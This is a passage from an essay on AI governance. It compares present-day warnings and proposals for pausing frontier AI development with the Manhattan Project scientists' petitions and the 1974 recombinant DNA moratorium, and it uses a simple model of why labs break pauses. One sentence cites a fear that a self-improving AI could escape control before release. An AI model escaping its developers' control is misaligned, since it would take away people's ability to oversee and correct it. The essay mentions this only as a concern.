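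The employees' statement of July 2026 was also less independent of the companies than it looked. Altman said that OpenAI helped shape its language, according to Axios. In 1945, by contrast, the Army stopped people from circulating Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge. OpenAI's help made the statement safer to sign, and therefore weaker evidence of what the company's employees would have written by themselves.

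Much of the evidence behind the public warnings is still private. Quartz noted in 2023 that OpenAI had withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. A reader who studies everything Amodei has written about dangerous models still cannot check it, which is a strong argument for giving outside evaluators access.

### Objecting to the pace of work

Szilard's petition concerned one decision about a nearly finished weapon. Everyone would know whether the President had granted the request, because he would either order an atomic attack or not.

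Pace is much harder to define because it has no agreed unit. A call for pacing is therefore easy to endorse but hard to enforce. It also makes the speaker somewhat less credible, since he can support pacing for years without having to stop anything. The biologists of 1974 avoided this problem by naming two kinds of experiment. Amodei moved in the same direction in November with a 60-day wait before a company uses a new model in its research, which an inspector could check.

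An objection to the pace of development can come in time to affect decisions. Franck's committee, by contrast, finished its report ten days after the Interim Committee had advised using the bomb. The closest nuclear precedent for the AI warnings is therefore the 1949 advice, which came before anyone knew how to build a hydrogen bomb.

Gibbons gives another reason to object early. The harm from a nuclear weapon comes directly from its use, whereas much of the harm from AI could come from people misusing a model after a company has released it. By then there is no single decision left to petition against. Coxon's fear of self-improving AI is also a reason to object early, because such a system might escape control before anyone released it.

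### Builders who can slow down but have rivals

Amodei can delay a model, a power Szilard did not have over the bomb. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be better off holding back together but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do.

Biologists in 1974 competed fiercely too, and yet they all kept to the moratorium. A simple model helps explain the difference. Let G be what a laboratory gains by breaking a pause, d the chance that others find out, and L what the laboratory loses if they do. It has a selfish reason to keep to the pause when

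G < d × L

In 1974, the gain from breaking the moratorium was mostly scientific credit. A biologist could get that credit only by publishing the experiment, which would reveal the breach, so the chance of discovery, d, was close to 1. The loss could be heavy, because most of these scientists relied on public grants and on the good opinion of the people who had called for the moratorium. With an invented gain of 10 and loss of 50, a laboratory would have reason to comply as long as d was above 0.2.

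A frontier AI company can profit from a model in secret by using it to help build the next one, which lowers d. The company does not depend on a public funding agency that could cut it off, and being first may be worth much more than a publication. If the gain is 100 and the loss is still 50, the company comes out ahead by breaking the pause even when discovery is certain. Berg gave a related explanation, reported by Quartz, that most researchers in the field in the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could get together and voice their opinions.

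The race to clone the insulin gene is a useful test because it came soon after Asilomar and involved some of the same people. Yi cites an observer in Herbert Boyer's laboratory who found the young scientists there intensely competitive, and for whom "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among them. The researcher who used an uncertified plasmid apparently confused approval with certification. Another competitor, Biogen, worked in a high-containment laboratory in Britain after getting caught up in the dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Genentech avoided the rules by using an artificial gene. Once there was a large prize, scientists looked for ways around the restrictions, and most of the ways they found were legal.

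A pause among AI companies would therefore need enforcement as well as good intentions. Evaluators inside each company would make cheating more likely to be discovered, and legal penalties would increase what a company lost if it were caught. If the pause bound every competitor, companies would also be less tempted to cheat out of fear that others already were. Because there are few frontier companies, a pause would be easier to supervise than a rule for all the world's biology laboratories, though Chinese companies would be much harder to inspect.

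Such rules need not ruin an industry. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation of recombinant DNA around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. It also has Harvard and MIT, so the rules can't fully explain the cluster, but they clearly did not drive the industry away.

Builders have cited rivals as a reason to continue since before the Manhattan Project. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham. They thought an atomic bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also wrote that Germany might be developing one, and that the most effective reply would be a similar weapon. James Chadwick concluded in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable.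 He started taking sleeping pills, and two years later became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it for some of the same reasons. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and agency, and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. These cases support the essay's view of scientists who act together, but it is too hopeful about those who act alone. The more than 1,300 people who signed the AI employees' statement include several of the companies' chief scientists. They could probably slow their employers down if they jointly refused certain work, but the statement did not commit them to refuse anything.

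The AI companies have better grounds for fearing rivals than Frisch and Peierls had, because their competitors are already selling models, while the German bomb project never became a major effort. Competition makes the warnings harder to act on, but it is no reason to disbelieve them. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "inevitable", because the word excuses the person who uses it.

### A government that resists slowing

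The American government also refused to hold back in 1945 and 1950, but it owned the bomb project and could have stopped it with an order. In 2026 private companies are building frontier AI, and President Trump wants the United States to win the race. His administration might also acquire a financial interest in the companies' success. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* says senior officials have reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in the major AI companies, and that Altman floated the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily.

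People who want to speed up AI development use nuclear analogies as readily as people who want to control it. Gibbons cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Martin and Halina had earlier found, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, that such calls were common.

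On the other side, Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* argues that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warning of an arms race, started one, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The article omits that Oppenheimer advised using the bomb on Japan and that Soviet scientists had begun work on their own bomb in 1943. The analogy is too flexible to settle what a government should do about AI.

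A reluctant government makes warnings harder to act on. It also makes them a little less credible, because a company can safely ask for limits that it expects officials to refuse. While companies were asking the government to organise a slowdown, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI told the companies to set up a joint pacing framework themselves, and to do so immediately. Their statement, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The antitrust lawsuit filed later that month suggests that waiting for the government is not merely an excuse.

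### Disagreement over how to measure the danger

The Franck committee could express the danger of the bomb in tons of TNT and square miles of city. People who warn about AI have no such unit, and their numbers can be hard to interpret because two people may mean very different things by the same one. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that Elon Musk gives the same range for the chance that killer robots will murder everyone. Yet Garton Ash quotes Hinton as saying, "My intuition is, we're toast", while Musk predicts "an age of amazing abundance".

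In 2015, Grace compared recombinant DNA with AI to see whether people preparing for advanced AI could learn from Asilomar. She found that neither risk was obviously easier to evaluate. She thought AI was the less familiar problem, because health workers could use gloves and quarantine against a new germ, while nobody had a policy ready for complete unemployment or government by non-humans. She also thought leading scientists had supported the DNA warning more strongly, since AI researchers were rarely the ones leading action on AI risk. That is no longer true, as Hinton, Bengio and several companies' chief scientists have now warned in public. Their warnings make the concern more credible than it was in 2015, but they don't make the percentages they give for the risk more precise.

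A warning is harder to act on without a measure of the risk, because nobody can say when a limit should begin or end. Regulators could start with strict recombinant DNA rules and then relax them because experiments soon showed how weak the standard laboratory bacteria were. Berg and Singer recommended the same approach for other uncertain hazards. AI companies and their critics have not agreed on what result would justify relaxing a rule. METR has measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, but fast progress is dangerous only if safety work fails to keep up. Lawmakers can still set limits on particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without first agreeing on the odds of extinction.
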